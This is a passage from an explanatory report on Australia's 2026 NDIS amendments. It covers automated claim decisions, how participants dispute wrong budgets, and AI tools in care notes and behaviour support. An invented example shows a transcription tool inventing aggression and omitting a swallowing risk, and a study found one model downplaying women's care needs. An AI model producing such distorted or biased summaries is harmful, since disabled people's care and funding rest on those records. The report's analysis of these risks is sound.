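| 45 | Payment of NDIS amounts | Rejecting a claim that would exceed the funding in a plan |
| 45A | Claims for payment | Rejecting a claim that is late, incomplete or from the wrong person |
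| 45C | Maximum amounts payable | Supporting the processing of claims and payments |

Three of these deal with payments, and the government has mostly presented the law as being about payments. *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a July fact sheet from the department, describes the law as allowing computer systems to do "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims and payments.

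Section 33 is different because it governs the plan itself. The department wants programs to sort supports into groups, which should make the groups more consistent. But the Parliamentary Library read the Bill as also allowing automated decisions to approve old framework plans. The list names all of section 33, not just the part about grouping, so the library's wider reading seems right. Some participants will keep such plans until 2030. The law does not rule out a program approving one, but the program would have to meet the further conditions for decisions that involve judgement.

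The Minister can add to the list by legislative instrument, a form of law that a minister makes and either house of Parliament can reject. The Minister may add any provision of the NDIS Act or of legislative instruments made under it. If the provision involves judgement, the Minister must first be satisfied that automating it is appropriate.

One candidate the department has named is checking whether applicants meet the age and residence requirements in sections 22 and 23. Another is new framework planning, including the needs assessment in section 32L and the budget method in section 32K. The department left both off the initial list because it had not finished designing the process or negotiating with the states and territories. It expects planning to involve "at least computer assisted decision making".

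The new rules mostly don't cover decisions that a computer only assists. According to a note in section 59B, the NDIA does not need this authority for a program that only helps a person decide, for example by calculating an amount or recommending an outcome. From April 2027 the agency could therefore have a program calculate every new framework budget and a delegate approve it, without the Minister adding anything to the list.

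The department regards having a human decide after a computer makes a recommendation as a safeguard, because the human can "correct or adjust" the recommendation. This is a safeguard only if the delegate can change the figure, and NDIA managers have said delegates will not be able to do so for new framework budgets. The participant might also lose the protection of the duties that apply when a program formally takes the decision, so a $90,000 support budget could have fewer legal safeguards against computer error than an automated payment for a shower chair.

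The automation provisions also do not cover changes that need no decision by anyone. For instance, when the Minister raises plan amounts to match rising prices, the law changes the amount and a computer applies it.

### When a program may exercise judgement

Many NDIS decisions require what the Act calls an evaluative determination, which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Under section 45A, for example, the NDIA may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that the right person made it, in the right form and on time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so even a routine payment involves an evaluative determination.

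A computer program can make a determination only if the chief executive has first issued a standard operating procedure instrument under section 59D. The instrument lists circumstances and states how the determination must always be made when they exist. The chief executive must be satisfied that a computer can establish those circumstances objectively, and that the result is consistent with how the chief executive may decide.

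In an abstract example, the department imagines an instrument under which circumstances A to D always lead to "yes", circumstances E to H always lead to "no", and any other case goes to a human. Its practical example is a claim for low-cost assistive technology (equipment that helps with everyday tasks). A program could approve the claim if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and is consistent with the participant's plan.

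The memorandum sets out five questions for such a case. In an invented example, a woman claims $140 for a shower chair, and the instrument approves listed items that cost less than $500.

1. Has the chief executive authorised a program to act under this provision? If not, an official decides her claim.
2. Is there a standard operating procedure instrument for this judgement? Without one, the program cannot make it.
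3. Does her claim fit the circumstances in the instrument? The price is below $500, the chair is on the list and her plan covers bathroom equipment, so it does. A $700 chair would go to an official.
4. Can a computer establish those circumstances objectively? It can compare a price with a limit. If the instrument asked whether the chair was suitable for her, an official would have to decide.
5. Does the instrument set an outcome for those circumstances? Here it is approval, so the program can approve the claim. If it set none, an official would take over.

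For each claim, the program determines only the answer to the third question. The chief executive settles the other four in advance, when authorising the program and writing the instrument. An unusual case therefore reaches a human only if the program can detect from its records that the case is unusual.

Late claims show the difficulty. According to the Parliamentary Library, the Bill shortened the time for making a claim from two years to 90 days and allowed late claims only in exceptional circumstances. The change was due to start on 1 December 2026. The department treats checking whether a claim is on time as suitable for automation, and a program can calculate whether 90 days have passed.

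A man who manages his own funding might claim on day 97 because he spent two months in a psychiatric ward. If the instrument approves claims made on time and sends late ones to an official, he can explain what happened. If it rejects everything after day 90, nobody considers his explanation before the refusal. The second version would arguably be unlawful, because the chief executive has to allow for exceptional circumstances, but he would still have to discover the problem and contest it while unwell.

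So it matters a great deal whether an instrument allows a program to refuse claims. The shower-chair procedure can only approve a claim or refer it to a person. If it doesn't approve an eligible claim, the woman waits longer for an official to look at it. A program that can reject claims may leave her with an unpaid bill, and the department plans to use programs for some rejections.

The word "always" also matters because Australian courts ordinarily expect an official with a discretion to consider the individual case, even if the agency has a policy on how to use it. Similarly, English councils may use a funding formula only as a starting point. The NDIA's program, by contrast, goes straight to the set result in the circumstances listed in an instrument. This is harmless when those circumstances settle the matter, as they do when someone makes a claim without the authority to do so, but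 it would be much less safe for deciding how much overnight help a person needs.

The chief executive must publish the proposed text of an instrument on the NDIA's website seven days before making it. The House of Representatives added this requirement in July. The final instrument goes on the Federal Register of Legislation, but Parliament cannot reject it, although it can reject the Minister's list. The department has not described any duty to invite comments or respond to them. Seven days is very little time to object before the rule takes effect, especially for a person who needs an Easy Read version or has to arrange for a supporter to go through the text with them.

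### The duty to take "all reasonable steps"

Section 59E requires the chief executive to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could validly do. The department's examples include legal advice on the program's rules, system testing, risk assessments, audits and an oversight committee. Which steps are reasonable depends on the circumstances, although the Minister can make particular steps compulsory.

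Testing is important even for routine calculations. Brennan and colleagues cite an ANAO audit of the age pension, whose fortnightly rates a government computer system calculates. The ANAO estimated that pensioners received $1.33 billion too little and $3.67 billion too much between July 2021 and June 2024. Incorrect information from pensioners can also produce a wrong payment, so these figures do not measure software faults alone. But they show how large the total error can become when a system makes small payments to many people.

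Under section 59E(3), a breach of the duty does not make a program's action invalid. For example, the NDIA might install a claims program without testing it, and the program might pay one woman correctly but refuse another because it misreads a date. The payment remains valid despite the missing test. The second woman can challenge the refusal because her claim was on time, but she cannot have it set aside merely because nobody tested the program.

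The department argues that thousands of automated decisions a day have to be legally certain, since doubt about their validity could disrupt participants' support. This is a good reason to protect payments, because nobody would benefit if a missing test report left a worker's wages for last month without a legal basis. It is a weaker reason to protect refusals, and Parliament could have limited the clause to actions in the participant's favour. The NDIA might reply that people could then overturn correct refusals because of a gap in its paperwork, but it could test the program and make the same refusals again.

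The department says the clause does not affect the availability of judicial review. People can still go to court, but they lose one argument they might have used there. That argument would be most valuable when a fault is invisible in an individual file, like the coding mistake in Arkansas, because a person may be able to show that an agency skipped its tests long before anyone can identify what the software got wrong.

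The protection has limits. A further note to section 59E states that an action may be invalid even if the chief executive took every reasonable step, so careful testing cannot make an unlawful rule lawful. The Act also protects a decision when the NDIA fails to mention the program's role in a notice, but the department describes no similar protection when a program makes an evaluative determination without the required instrument. A participant affected by such a determination would probably have a much stronger case.

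The chief executive must include in the NDIA's annual report the kinds of automated action that turned out to be wrong and the kinds that the chief executive replaced, but does not have to report how many there were. This duty applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 27 August 2026. The agency's reporting year starts on 1 July, so on that wording the first compulsory information will cover 2027–28 and will not appear until after June 2028. The chief executive could choose to publish it sooner and to include numbers.

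An independent reviewer will examine the 2026 amendments in 2029. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing lists the subjects the review must cover, including access to the scheme, outcomes for participants, and rights of review and appeal. The list does not include automation, but to assess appeals properly, the reviewer would almost certainly need to ask how many began with a computer's decision.

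### Objections and the government's replies

Brennan and colleagues, of the Human Technology Institute, knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised programs to make discretionary decisions. In their submission to the Senate inquiry in May, they warned against giving the agency a "blank cheque". They proposed that programs should generally not exercise discretion or make evaluative judgements, except where this clearly benefits the person affected. Their proposal would allow automatic approval of a shower chair but not automatic refusal on an evaluative ground.

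The government answers that section 59D already leaves genuine discretion to humans, because an instrument may cover only objective circumstances. The two sides may therefore agree about many simple cases, but they disagree about who should decide which cases are simple. The Act gives that judgement to the chief executive, who also runs the agency that wants to process claims faster. The institute wanted Parliament to specify in the Act which cases are simple.

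It made a similar objection to the Minister's power to expand the list. Brennan and colleagues wanted Parliament to name each automated provision in an Act. Failing that, they wanted to stop the Minister from adding provisions that involve discretion or whose automation would in substance reduce a person's rights of review. The department replied that it had listed only provisions it was confident about, and that the Minister could add others once the necessary work was complete. It also pointed to parliamentary scrutiny of the Minister's instruments.

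This scrutiny has some value because either house can reject an instrument. But members cannot amend an instrument as they could a bill, and it usually takes effect unless someone moves to reject it. New framework budgets will determine how much help hundreds of thousands of people receive. Letting a program set those budgets would be a bigger step than automating claims, and it would be better for Parliament to debate it in a new bill.

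The department also disagreed with Brennan and colleagues about the ban on delegation. The department believes the ban ensures the highest level of accountability, while Brennan and colleagues wanted to delete it so that ordinary officers could replace a program's wrong decisions. The law could meet both aims by reserving the decision to automate for the chief executive and letting trained officers correct the errors.

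The institute also asked Parliament to write specific duties into the Act, including testing, public technical information and oversight by an outside body. The government instead relies mainly on the general duty to take reasonable steps and on internal checks reported to senior NDIA managers. It did agree to publish proposed instruments in advance. This partly meets van Toorn's demand, quoted by the Parliamentary Library, for scrutiny of the algorithm, its modelling, classification rules and training data. Readers of a published instrument can see the rules for making a judgement but cannot tell from it whether the software follows them.

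The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised another fixed rule in the same Bill. If the NDIA pays a claim and the participant does not keep the required record, the payment becomes a debt. The Ombudsman called this potentially "a very blunt instrument" that could punish honest mistakes and leave participants responsible for a provider's paperwork.

The government responded with amendments in August. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the NDIA must now tell a participant that a debt exists and why, and allow 28 days for a response. The participant can also offer other evidence that they received the service. Debt decisions are not on the automation list, but the Minister could add them. A program can easily detect a missing record, but deciding whether a bank statement and text messages prove that a support worker turned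 up takes judgement. The amendments will help participants most if a person makes that decision.

### Waiting for government-wide rules

The NDIS provisions are the latest of many that allow computers to make decisions under federal law. By 2024, federal Acts contained 46 such provisions, according to Brennan and colleagues, who described them as ad hoc, with inconsistent safeguards and in many cases none. They want the government to check every provision against the Ombudsman's guide to good practice in automated decision-making and amend those that fall short.

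The Robodebt royal commission recommended a general framework that would set common standards for every agency. The government consulted on it in late 2024 but had still not developed it by July 2026. Brennan and colleagues argue that the framework would make agencies consider risks and lawfulness at the start. At present, an agency can build a system first and ask Parliament for authority later. The NDIA's claims processing partly fits this description, though paying so many claims by hand was never realistic.

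Version 2.0 of the federal policy on responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to name officials accountable for AI, keep a register of the AI uses it covers, assess their impact and publish an AI transparency statement. These requirements do not bind the NDIA. Even if they did, they might not cover a claims program that follows fixed rules, because such a program may not count as AI. The NDIA could adopt the same duties voluntarily and apply them to all its automated decisions, including those made by simple formulas.

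After Parliament passed the new law, the NDIA told participants that some changes were already in effect and that it would contact the people affected. Anyone who wants to know whether computer programs are taking NDIS decisions can check the agency's website for the list of automated provisions, and the Federal Register of Legislation for standard operating procedure instruments. If no instrument covers a judgement, an official still has to make it.

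## How a participant learns of a wrong decision and has it corrected

In a hypothetical case, a participant named Ruth receives a new framework plan in June 2027 that pays for 22 hours of help a week, but she needs 30. She would have got 30 hours if her score had reached 40 points, a threshold invented for this example, but her assessor recorded 39 instead of 41. To recover the missing eight hours, Ruth has to notice the error, work out where it happened and choose the right procedure before its deadline.

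Most of a participant's rights are in sections 99 to 103 of the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2013), as the Act stood in November 2025. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing wrote in its memorandum on the 2026 amendments that automation does not change rights to merits review.

| Route | Time limit | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the NDIA | No deadline in the NDIS Act | Nothing directly, but it may lead staff to find a mistake |
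| Substituted decision | No deadline for the chief executive | A computer program's action, from the day it happened |
| Internal review | Request within 3 months of receiving the notice | Any part of a reviewable decision, within the rules |
| Administrative Review Tribunal | Usually 28 days after the internal review decision | Whatever the NDIA could have changed |
| Federal Court | Usually 28 days after the tribunal's decision | An unlawful decision, which normally goes back for a new one |

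The 28-day limits come from general legislation on tribunals and courts, and a participant can ask for more time.

### A letter with reasons, or no letter

Section 99 lists the approval of a participant's budget as a reviewable decision, so the NDIA must send Ruth written notice with reasons and tell her that she can ask for a review. If it doesn't, the decision still stands, but she keeps her right to a review.

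Under the general law on federal decisions, written reasons should include the main findings of fact and the evidence for them. The reasons Ruth receives ought to include her score and how the budget method turned it into 22 hours. If the letter says only that a delegate applied the method, she can't tell that she was one point below the threshold.

When a computer program takes an action and another provision requires notice of it, section 59E requires the notice to state that a program was responsible. Section 59E doesn't itself require a notice, so if no other provision does, a participant may never learn that a program acted. If the NDIA sends a notice but leaves out the program's role, the action is still valid.

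The department defends this last rule by saying that the omission would probably be an administrative error and that undoing the decision would be disruptive. It adds that a person might learn of the program's role from a standard operating procedure instrument or from the list of automated provisions on the NDIA's website. That is a lot to expect of someone with no reason to suspect that a program was involved. She also cannot learn from the list whether a program or an official handled her own case.

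The NDIA's letter to Ruth may not mention the program that calculated her hours. New framework budgets are not on the automation list, and a delegate approves her plan, so in law the software only assists the delegate.

### What she can find out about the calculation

The most useful document for Ruth is her needs assessment report. The Act requires the chief executive to give her a copy as soon as practicable after receiving it, though not necessarily before a delegate approves the budget. She can go through it with someone who knows her and compare each answer with an ordinary week. If the assessor selected "weekly" for help Ruth needs every day, that answer is probably why the decision was wrong.

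The calculation may also use information that is not in the report. The participant may need to make a freedom of information request to get it, and an agency normally has 30 days to answer, about a third of the time she has to seek a review. It is safer to request the review first, because the Act does not require her to explain the error or supply evidence when she asks.

A new duty under the Privacy Act, due to start on 10 December 2026, will require a little more disclosure. It applies to federal agencies, including the NDIA, and to private organisations covered by the Act. These are mainly businesses with a turnover of more than $3 million a year and smaller ones that provide health services, so the duty will not apply to some small disability providers.

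An organisation's privacy policy must cover any program that uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one, if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must state the kinds of personal information these programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help people make.

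This duty goes further than section 59E in one respect, because it covers software that calculates a budget for a delegate to approve. By the time Ruth gets her plan, the NDIA's privacy policy should mention the calculation even if her letter does not. But the policy is general, so she won't learn from it what her score was, how much weight it carried or whether a program made a mistake in her case. The duty also gives her no right to have a person decide instead.

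### Complaints and substituted decisions

Under section 59B, the chief executive can replace a program's decision if the program's action was "not correct or preferable". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing gives the examples of a program that relied on inaccurate data and one that did not interpret relevant information properly. The new decision can take effect as early as the day of the original action.

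Suppose a computer program refuses a man's $600 physiotherapy claim because it misreads the date of the appointment. The chief executive could approve the claim and backdate the approval to the day of the refusal, which would leave the man no worse off financially. But the man cannot insist on this, because the chief executive "may", rather than must, substitute a decision. The department describes no procedure for requesting a substitution, no deadline for considering a request and no duty to explain a refusal to act.

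The department advises someone in his position to complain to the NDIA. An official who looks into the complaint may find the misread date but cannot replace the decision, because the chief executive is not allowed to delegate this power. The case would have to go to the chief executive, whose agency processes hundreds of thousands of claims a day. Resubmitting the claim with a note about the date might be quicker, if the 90-day limit for claims has not passed.

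If the NDIA handles a complaint badly, the participant can go to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can investigate and make recommendations but cannot overturn the decision. Section 100 does not pause the three-month limit for internal review while the NDIA or the Ombudsman considers the complaint.

Substitution is no use to Ruth in any case. It applies only to a program's action, and a delegate approved her budget.

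### Internal review, and a request that wastes time

Ruth can ask for an internal review in writing, in person or by phone, and whoever takes an oral request must write it down. An official who took no part in the original decision then reconsiders it and can confirm the budget, vary it or replace it. Unless the rules set a different period, the reviewer has 90 days. (The 2026 amendments let the chief executive personally review a program's decision, despite being legally responsible for it.)

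A participant has to be careful which kind of request she makes. The NDIA warns participants that it does not use plan changes to review its earlier decisions. Yet according to Lyons, general manager Desmond Lee told the Queensland staff briefing that a request under section 48, which deals with plan reassessments, was the first step for a participant who thinks an assessment is wrong.

Ruth could lose her case if she follows that advice. Under the 2026 amendments, a participant can request an unscheduled reassessment only after a significant and ongoing change in their functional capacity and support needs, or in their living, education, work or informal support arrangements. The first assessment got Ruth's needs wrong, but they have not changed since. According to abilityNEWS, the supporting evidence should usually be less than four months old and date from after the current plan began.

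If the NDIA does not answer a reassessment request within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explained in August. The participant can then seek a review of the refusal, which is better than waiting indefinitely. But by then Ruth's three months to challenge the original budget would have almost or entirely run out, and the reviewer would probably ask whether her circumstances had changed, which they had not.

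It is safer to request an internal review and ask for a replacement assessment as part of it. *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), a fact sheet published in January by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, sets out this route. The replacement can cover all or part of the original assessment, and the participant's assessed needs may rise, fall or stay the same as a result. A partial replacement would suit Ruth, since the NDIA could correct the disputed answer without reopening the rest.

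It is unclear whether she can insist on a partial replacement. The rules on when a replacement must take place are still to come. In March, the advocacy organisation People with Disability Australia complained that the government had not explained how replacement assessments and plan variations would work (PWDA, 2026).

If the NDIA varies Ruth's funding or issues a new plan during the review, the review also covers the new decision. The same is true at the tribunal. The agency therefore can't end a dispute by changing the plan, and Ruth doesn't have to start again.

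### Whether the tribunal can change a new framework budget

If the internal review fails, Ruth can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART), an independent body that reconsiders government decisions. For a plan under the old framework, the tribunal can decide for itself which supports are reasonable and necessary, and change the plan to match.

NDIA managers told staff in November 2025 that this would not continue under the new framework. Lee said the agency's legal advice was that the tribunal could order another assessment if a participant persuaded it that the first was inaccurate. The NDIA would have to conduct the new assessment, because the tribunal could not bring in an outside party.

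Lyons (2025), in *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*, reported that executives had confirmed to a Senate committee that most participants would be unable to appeal their total funding to an outside body. Senator Anne Ruston objected that it was "not up to the NDIA to determine how the ART works". According to CathNews, Robyn Shannon, a deputy secretary of the health department, confirmed that the legislation allowing the change had passed Parliament the previous year.

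The January fact sheet from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing was more reassuring. It said the tribunal takes the original decision-maker's place, with the same powers and under the same rules. A note in section 32L of the Act supports this, giving the tribunal all the powers the chief executive had in making the original decision and requiring it to arrange a replacement assessment if it is satisfied that one is needed.

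The two accounts can be reconciled by looking at the chief executive's powers. Section 32K requires the NDIA to work out a budget by applying the method in the rules to the information in the needs assessment report, and the tribunal must do the same. It cannot give Ruth 30 hours merely because her evidence shows she needs them. But it can review I-CAN scores and budget amounts, and nothing in the November 2025 text limits it to sending the case back.

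The tribunal's options depend on where the error is. If Ruth's report had the correct score of 41 and a delegate had applied the amount for a lower score, the tribunal could apply the method correctly and approve 30 hours itself. If the report has the wrong score, as hers does, the tribunal can arrange a replacement assessment. On the wording of the Act, it could then approve a budget based on the new report, although it might instead return the case to the NDIA.

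Another woman might have a true score of 39 and still be unable to manage on 22 hours. Even with overwhelming evidence, the tribunal would have to apply the threshold and leave her budget at 22. Under an old framework plan, she could have won. Participants do keep the same path to review, as the government says, but it would give this woman no remedy. The department acknowledges in its fact sheet that "the content of a review will also change".

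Lee's statement that the NDIA must conduct every replacement assessment also looks too broad now, because the 2026 amendments allow the rules to name other people as assessors. A greater risk for Ruth is that the rules can specify when a replacement assessment must or must not happen, and the tribunal has to follow them. If the rules allowed a replacement only where an assessor had left questions unanswered, she might have no way to correct a report that was complete but contained a wrong answer. No tribunal has ruled on any of this, because nobody has a new framework plan yet.

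The Federal Court can hear an appeal from the tribunal on a question of law, such as whether the tribunal misread the budget method. A participant can also seek judicial review on the ground that the method goes beyond what the Act permits. In November 2025, section 32K required the Minister to be satisfied that the method adequately accounted for the variety of factors affecting a participant's needs. If a court struck down a rule, everyone whose budget depended on that rule could benefit, although the court would not choose Ruth's hours.

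### Rejected claims

Participants have weaker review rights for payment claims, which are the main thing the law now allows computer programs to decide. In November 2025, section 99 listed the approval of an old framework plan as reviewable, but not a refusal to pay a claim under section 45 or 45A. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing confirms in its memorandum that automating an action does not create a right to merits review where none existed.

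Section 100 requires written reasons only for reviewable decisions. A participant whose claim fails may therefore have no right under that section to be told why, and may not be owed the statement about a computer program either. The heading "Hidden limitations on internal and external review", from the Human Technology Institute's (2026) submission on the Bill, describes this problem fairly.

Ruth could encounter this problem while her review is under way. If her funding arrives every 13 weeks and covers 22 hours a week, but she keeps buying the 30 she needs, the money will run out after about nine and a half weeks. A program could then reject her provider's claims for exceeding the plan. She can seek a review of the budget but not of the rejected claims, although the same error caused both.

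Parliament gave computer programs express authority to refuse claims without giving participants a simple way to dispute a refusal. The government can reply that it has taken nothing away, since these refusals were not reviewable before. Judicial review is available, but going to the Federal Court over a $140 shower chair would not be sensible. Parliament could fix this by adding refused claims to the list in section 99. Under the November 2025 text, the NDIS rules could not do so, because they can make a decision reviewable only if it is made under the rules, and the NDIA refuses claims under the Act.

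### Debts

Under the August 2026 amendments, participants have 28 days to respond to a debt notice, and providers have 14. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says the NDIA must then send a further notice stating whether it intends to recover the money, and explain how and why it decided.

If the NDIA told Ruth that she owed $420 because she had no invoice for two shifts, she could offer other evidence of the shifts. The NDIA could also choose to waive the debt if recovering it would cost too much, because the amendments raised the limit for such waivers from $200 to $500.

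These steps give a person a chance to respond before the NDIA decides whether to recover the money. As under Robodebt, though, she may have to find old evidence to answer an accusation that the agency can generate from a missing record. She may also have a clearer right to merits review if she asks the NDIA to forgive a debt than if she says she owes nothing. The November 2025 list covered refusals to waive or write off a debt but not the finding that someone owed it, and the department's summary of the August amendments does not mention adding that finding.

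### Getting help in time

Section 7 of the NDIS Act requires anyone who gives a notice to a person with disability to explain it, as far as possible, in the language and way of communicating that the person is most likely to understand. A standard letter is not enough for a participant who communicates with picture symbols. Automation makes this duty easier to neglect, because a program can send the letter without anyone checking whether the participant can read it.

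The three-month limit can also start before a participant knows about the decision. Some participants have a correspondence nominee, a person appointed to receive their letters. Under section 82, a notice counts as reaching the participant on the day the nominee receives it. If the nominee leaves the envelope unopened for ten weeks, the participant has about three weeks left. The NDIA could reduce this risk by writing to both the participant and the nominee and recording that someone has explained the letter.

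Ruth might want a supporter to go through the needs report with her over several short visits and ask her what happens on a bad day as well as a good one. The supporter should explain that a replacement assessment could lower her budget as well as raise it. Ruth decides whether to take that risk.

Internal reviews and tribunal applications are free, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2025), but preparing a case takes time and skill. Legal aid commissions run advice clinics and represent some people at the tribunal and in the Federal Court. In *More support for people appealing decisions about the National Disability Insurance Scheme* (2026), National Legal Aid welcomed $14.7 million over two years to continue supplementary funding for this work, and reported that NDIS appeals had more than doubled since 2023–24.

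A year of that funding comes to about $1,030 for each of the 7,132 new tribunal cases in 2024–25. Other funding adds to it and not everyone needs a lawyer, but $1,030 buys little of a lawyer's time. Someone has to compare the needs report with medical evidence, check the calculation and ask for the right remedy. A participant who does this alone may spend months arguing about a threshold that the tribunal cannot change.

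Meanwhile the lower budget stays in force, because under section 100(7) the NDIA can still carry out its decision after a participant requests a review. If Ruth requests one two months after receiving the notice and the reviewer takes the full 90 days, she will have gone without about 170 hours of help, including showers, that a later budget increase cannot replace. The tribunal can suspend a decision while it considers a case, but her case would first have to reach the tribunal, and she would then have to apply for the suspension.

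Parliament has made one exception to the usual procedures, for people who need continuous 24-hour care. If the Minister reduces funding for a type of support across the scheme, these people will be able to seek a plan variation that maintains their care, but only in the 90 days after the cut applies to them. The exception does not cover someone like Ruth, who needs 30 hours a week.

The NDIA could follow the Idaho court and keep a participant's earlier level of personal care in place until a reviewer decides a budget dispute. This would cost the agency money, partly because some people would dispute a correct reduction to keep the funding for longer. The agency could limit the cost by requiring a request within 28 days and reviewing those cases first. It would then pay for care during its own delays, which currently leave Ruth with eight fewer hours of help a week.

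## AI in care notes, support plans and behaviour support

The notes Ruth's support workers write after each shift may be her best evidence that her score is wrong. If software drafted those notes, any mistakes it made are now in her evidence. A participant may not see an AI-drafted note or plan before someone acts on it.

### How generative AI gets into the record

An AI transcription tool records a conversation, turns the speech into text and summarises it. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, describe dozens of English councils piloting tools that put the summary straight into a standard template. This saves typing, but the language model may fill in a section on a subject nobody discussed. CARE, a British charity, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that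 studies AI's social effects, found 85 local authorities using transcription tools in social care.

NDIS therapists also use general chatbots. *AI in Clinical Practice*, a blog post by the provider Assistive Tech Australia, lists the common uses: turning rough session notes into structured ones, drafting funding letters from existing reports, and putting clinical findings into plain language for families. The post advises against asking a chatbot to justify a recommendation, because the therapist would be signing reasoning she never did.

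Software can also sort incident reports so that a manager reads the most serious first, much as the NDIS Commission planned to label the reports it receives. It can sort only what workers have written down, so a choking episode left out of a note triggers no alert. The Commission's contact centre uses AI to transcribe calls and analyse callers' sentiment, according to APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission*, a page that tracks changes in the agency's AI statement. Sentiment analysis may be wrong about a caller whose disability affects her speech, so a calm rating is a poor reason to give her complaint lower priority.

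Monitoring at home also produces records. If a bed sensor registers no movement all night, software might report that the man slept well, when he may have been awake and unable to turn over. In 2022 the NDIA released a framework for AI-enabled assistive technology. CSIRO, the national science agency, developed it around user experience, value, quality, safety, privacy and security, and human rights. For a sensor in someone's bedroom, the privacy and human rights questions include who receives the alerts and what they may do about them. If staff use a door alert to stop a man going out, they are using the device to restrict his movement.

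### How one wrong note spreads

In an invented example, Marcus has an intellectual disability and difficulty swallowing. His support worker dictates this at the end of an evening shift:

> Marcus had his thickened soup. He coughed twice, so I stopped and sat him up, and he settled. He wouldn't go into the bathroom at first. The fan was on and I think the noise upset him. He hit the door once. I turned the fan off and waited twenty minutes, then he showered and I did his back and hair. I handed him his tablets and he took them.

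The software turns it into a tidy note:

> Marcus ate dinner independently. He became aggressive when prompted to shower but showered after 20 minutes. He self-administered his medication. No health concerns.

The worker's paid hours have finished. The draft reads well, so she approves it.

A month later, a behaviour support practitioner asks a chatbot to summarise Marcus's notes, and the summary mentions "aggression during personal care". She doesn't know about the fan, so she might write an instruction for two workers to attend every shower, or for staff to lock the bathroom until he is calm. Locking the door would be a restrictive practice, and turning off the fan might have made it unnecessary. Nobody has told the next worker to watch for coughing or asked a speech pathologist to check his swallowing.

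The note can also affect Marcus's funding. Suppose his provider uses the same records to write a report for his support needs assessment. The report describes him as eating and taking medication without help, and omits that someone washed his back and hair. The assessor may then rate his needs too low and see no reason for the targeted assessment on swallowing. The false account of aggression could increase his behaviour support funding, so he might be funded for the wrong kind of help.

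By this stage the note, the plan and the provider's report all agree because they repeat the same unchecked draft. A delegate could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. Marcus's sister might read that he manages his own tablets and object that he never has. But if his cough is left out of the notes, she can only notice if she was there or someone tells her about it.

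### Time saved and errors reported

The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of transcription tools is the most relevant research on their everyday use. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr's commentary on the report (2026). Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reported that almost all the social workers described meaningful benefits, including less administration, better relationships with the people they supported and a better work-life balance.

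The institute also found that unpredictable outputs could put harmful inaccuracies into official documents. CARE mentions records with false warnings that a person was having suicidal thoughts. A support worker who believed such a warning might remove belongings from the person's room or check on them through the night.

Social workers accepted full responsibility for the tools, according to the extract in Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, but they differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what keeping a "human in the loop" involved. One worker might compare every sentence with the recording and another might only skim the summary for anything odd, yet both could honestly report that they had reviewed it. Councils mostly evaluated efficiency and paid less attention to effects on people receiving care. The institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited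 and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

Interviews can show what workers value and what has gone wrong, but they can't supply an error rate or the number of minutes saved. The best-known figure for time savings is a claim rather than a measurement. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said AI tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork. The Ada Lovelace Institute's project page, *Transcribing trust*, quoted the claim and called for evidence of real-world effects. Assistive Tech Australia also claims, without giving data, that AI saves clinicians hours each week.

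A fair measurement of the time an AI tool saves on care notes would include the time spent checking its drafts. Suppose, for illustration, that typing a note takes 10 minutes, dictating it takes 2, and comparing the draft with the dictation takes 4. The tool saves 4 minutes if the worker checks the draft and 8 if she doesn't. An evaluator who timed only the paperwork would count all 8 minutes as efficiency, even though 4 of them come from skipping the check.

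### Gender bias in summaries of care records

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because it may leave out one person's problems and mention another's. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested for this using social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London council's records. Rickman made a second version of each description, changing only the person's gender. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", with the same flat and the same difficulty walking. Any consistent difference between a model's summaries of the two versions therefore came from the model.

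Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two were from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and the other two were from 2019. Rickman used a standard called counterfactual fairness, which a model meets if changing only the person's gender would not change its output.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences, but Gemma's used more words about men's physical and mental health, described men's conditions more directly and downplayed women's needs more often. In an example from Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*, the summary of an 84-year-old man mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the matching summary for a woman described her as "independent" despite her limitations.

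Gemma also wrote about women more positively. On one measure, which classified each sentence as positive or negative, Rickman estimated in a March 2025 working paper that the women's versions scored 0.042 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is modest, but a more positive summary does not help someone whose hours of care depend on her difficulties.

Rickman did not test whether staff would give the women less care after reading the summaries. The people in the study had an average age of 82, and the study excluded descriptions longer than 500 words and any that mentioned domestic violence. Records about younger people with disability may be longer and more complicated. Both 2024 models were small and are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how current products behave.

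The method will still be useful after these models are replaced. A provider could change the gender in 50 old, de-identified notes, run both versions through a tool it is thinking of buying, and compare what the summaries include. The difference between Llama 3 and Gemma is a good reason to test the particular product rather than rely on a general opinion about AI.

### The NDIS Commission's position on behaviour support plans

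A behaviour support plan can directly affect a participant's freedom. The NDIS Commission's February 2026 position statement, *Use of artificial intelligence in the development of behaviour support plans*, neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, so no supplier can truthfully claim that the Commission has approved its product for this purpose. Providers may use AI tools to develop and review plans if they meet their legal obligations.

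The Commission names five risks:

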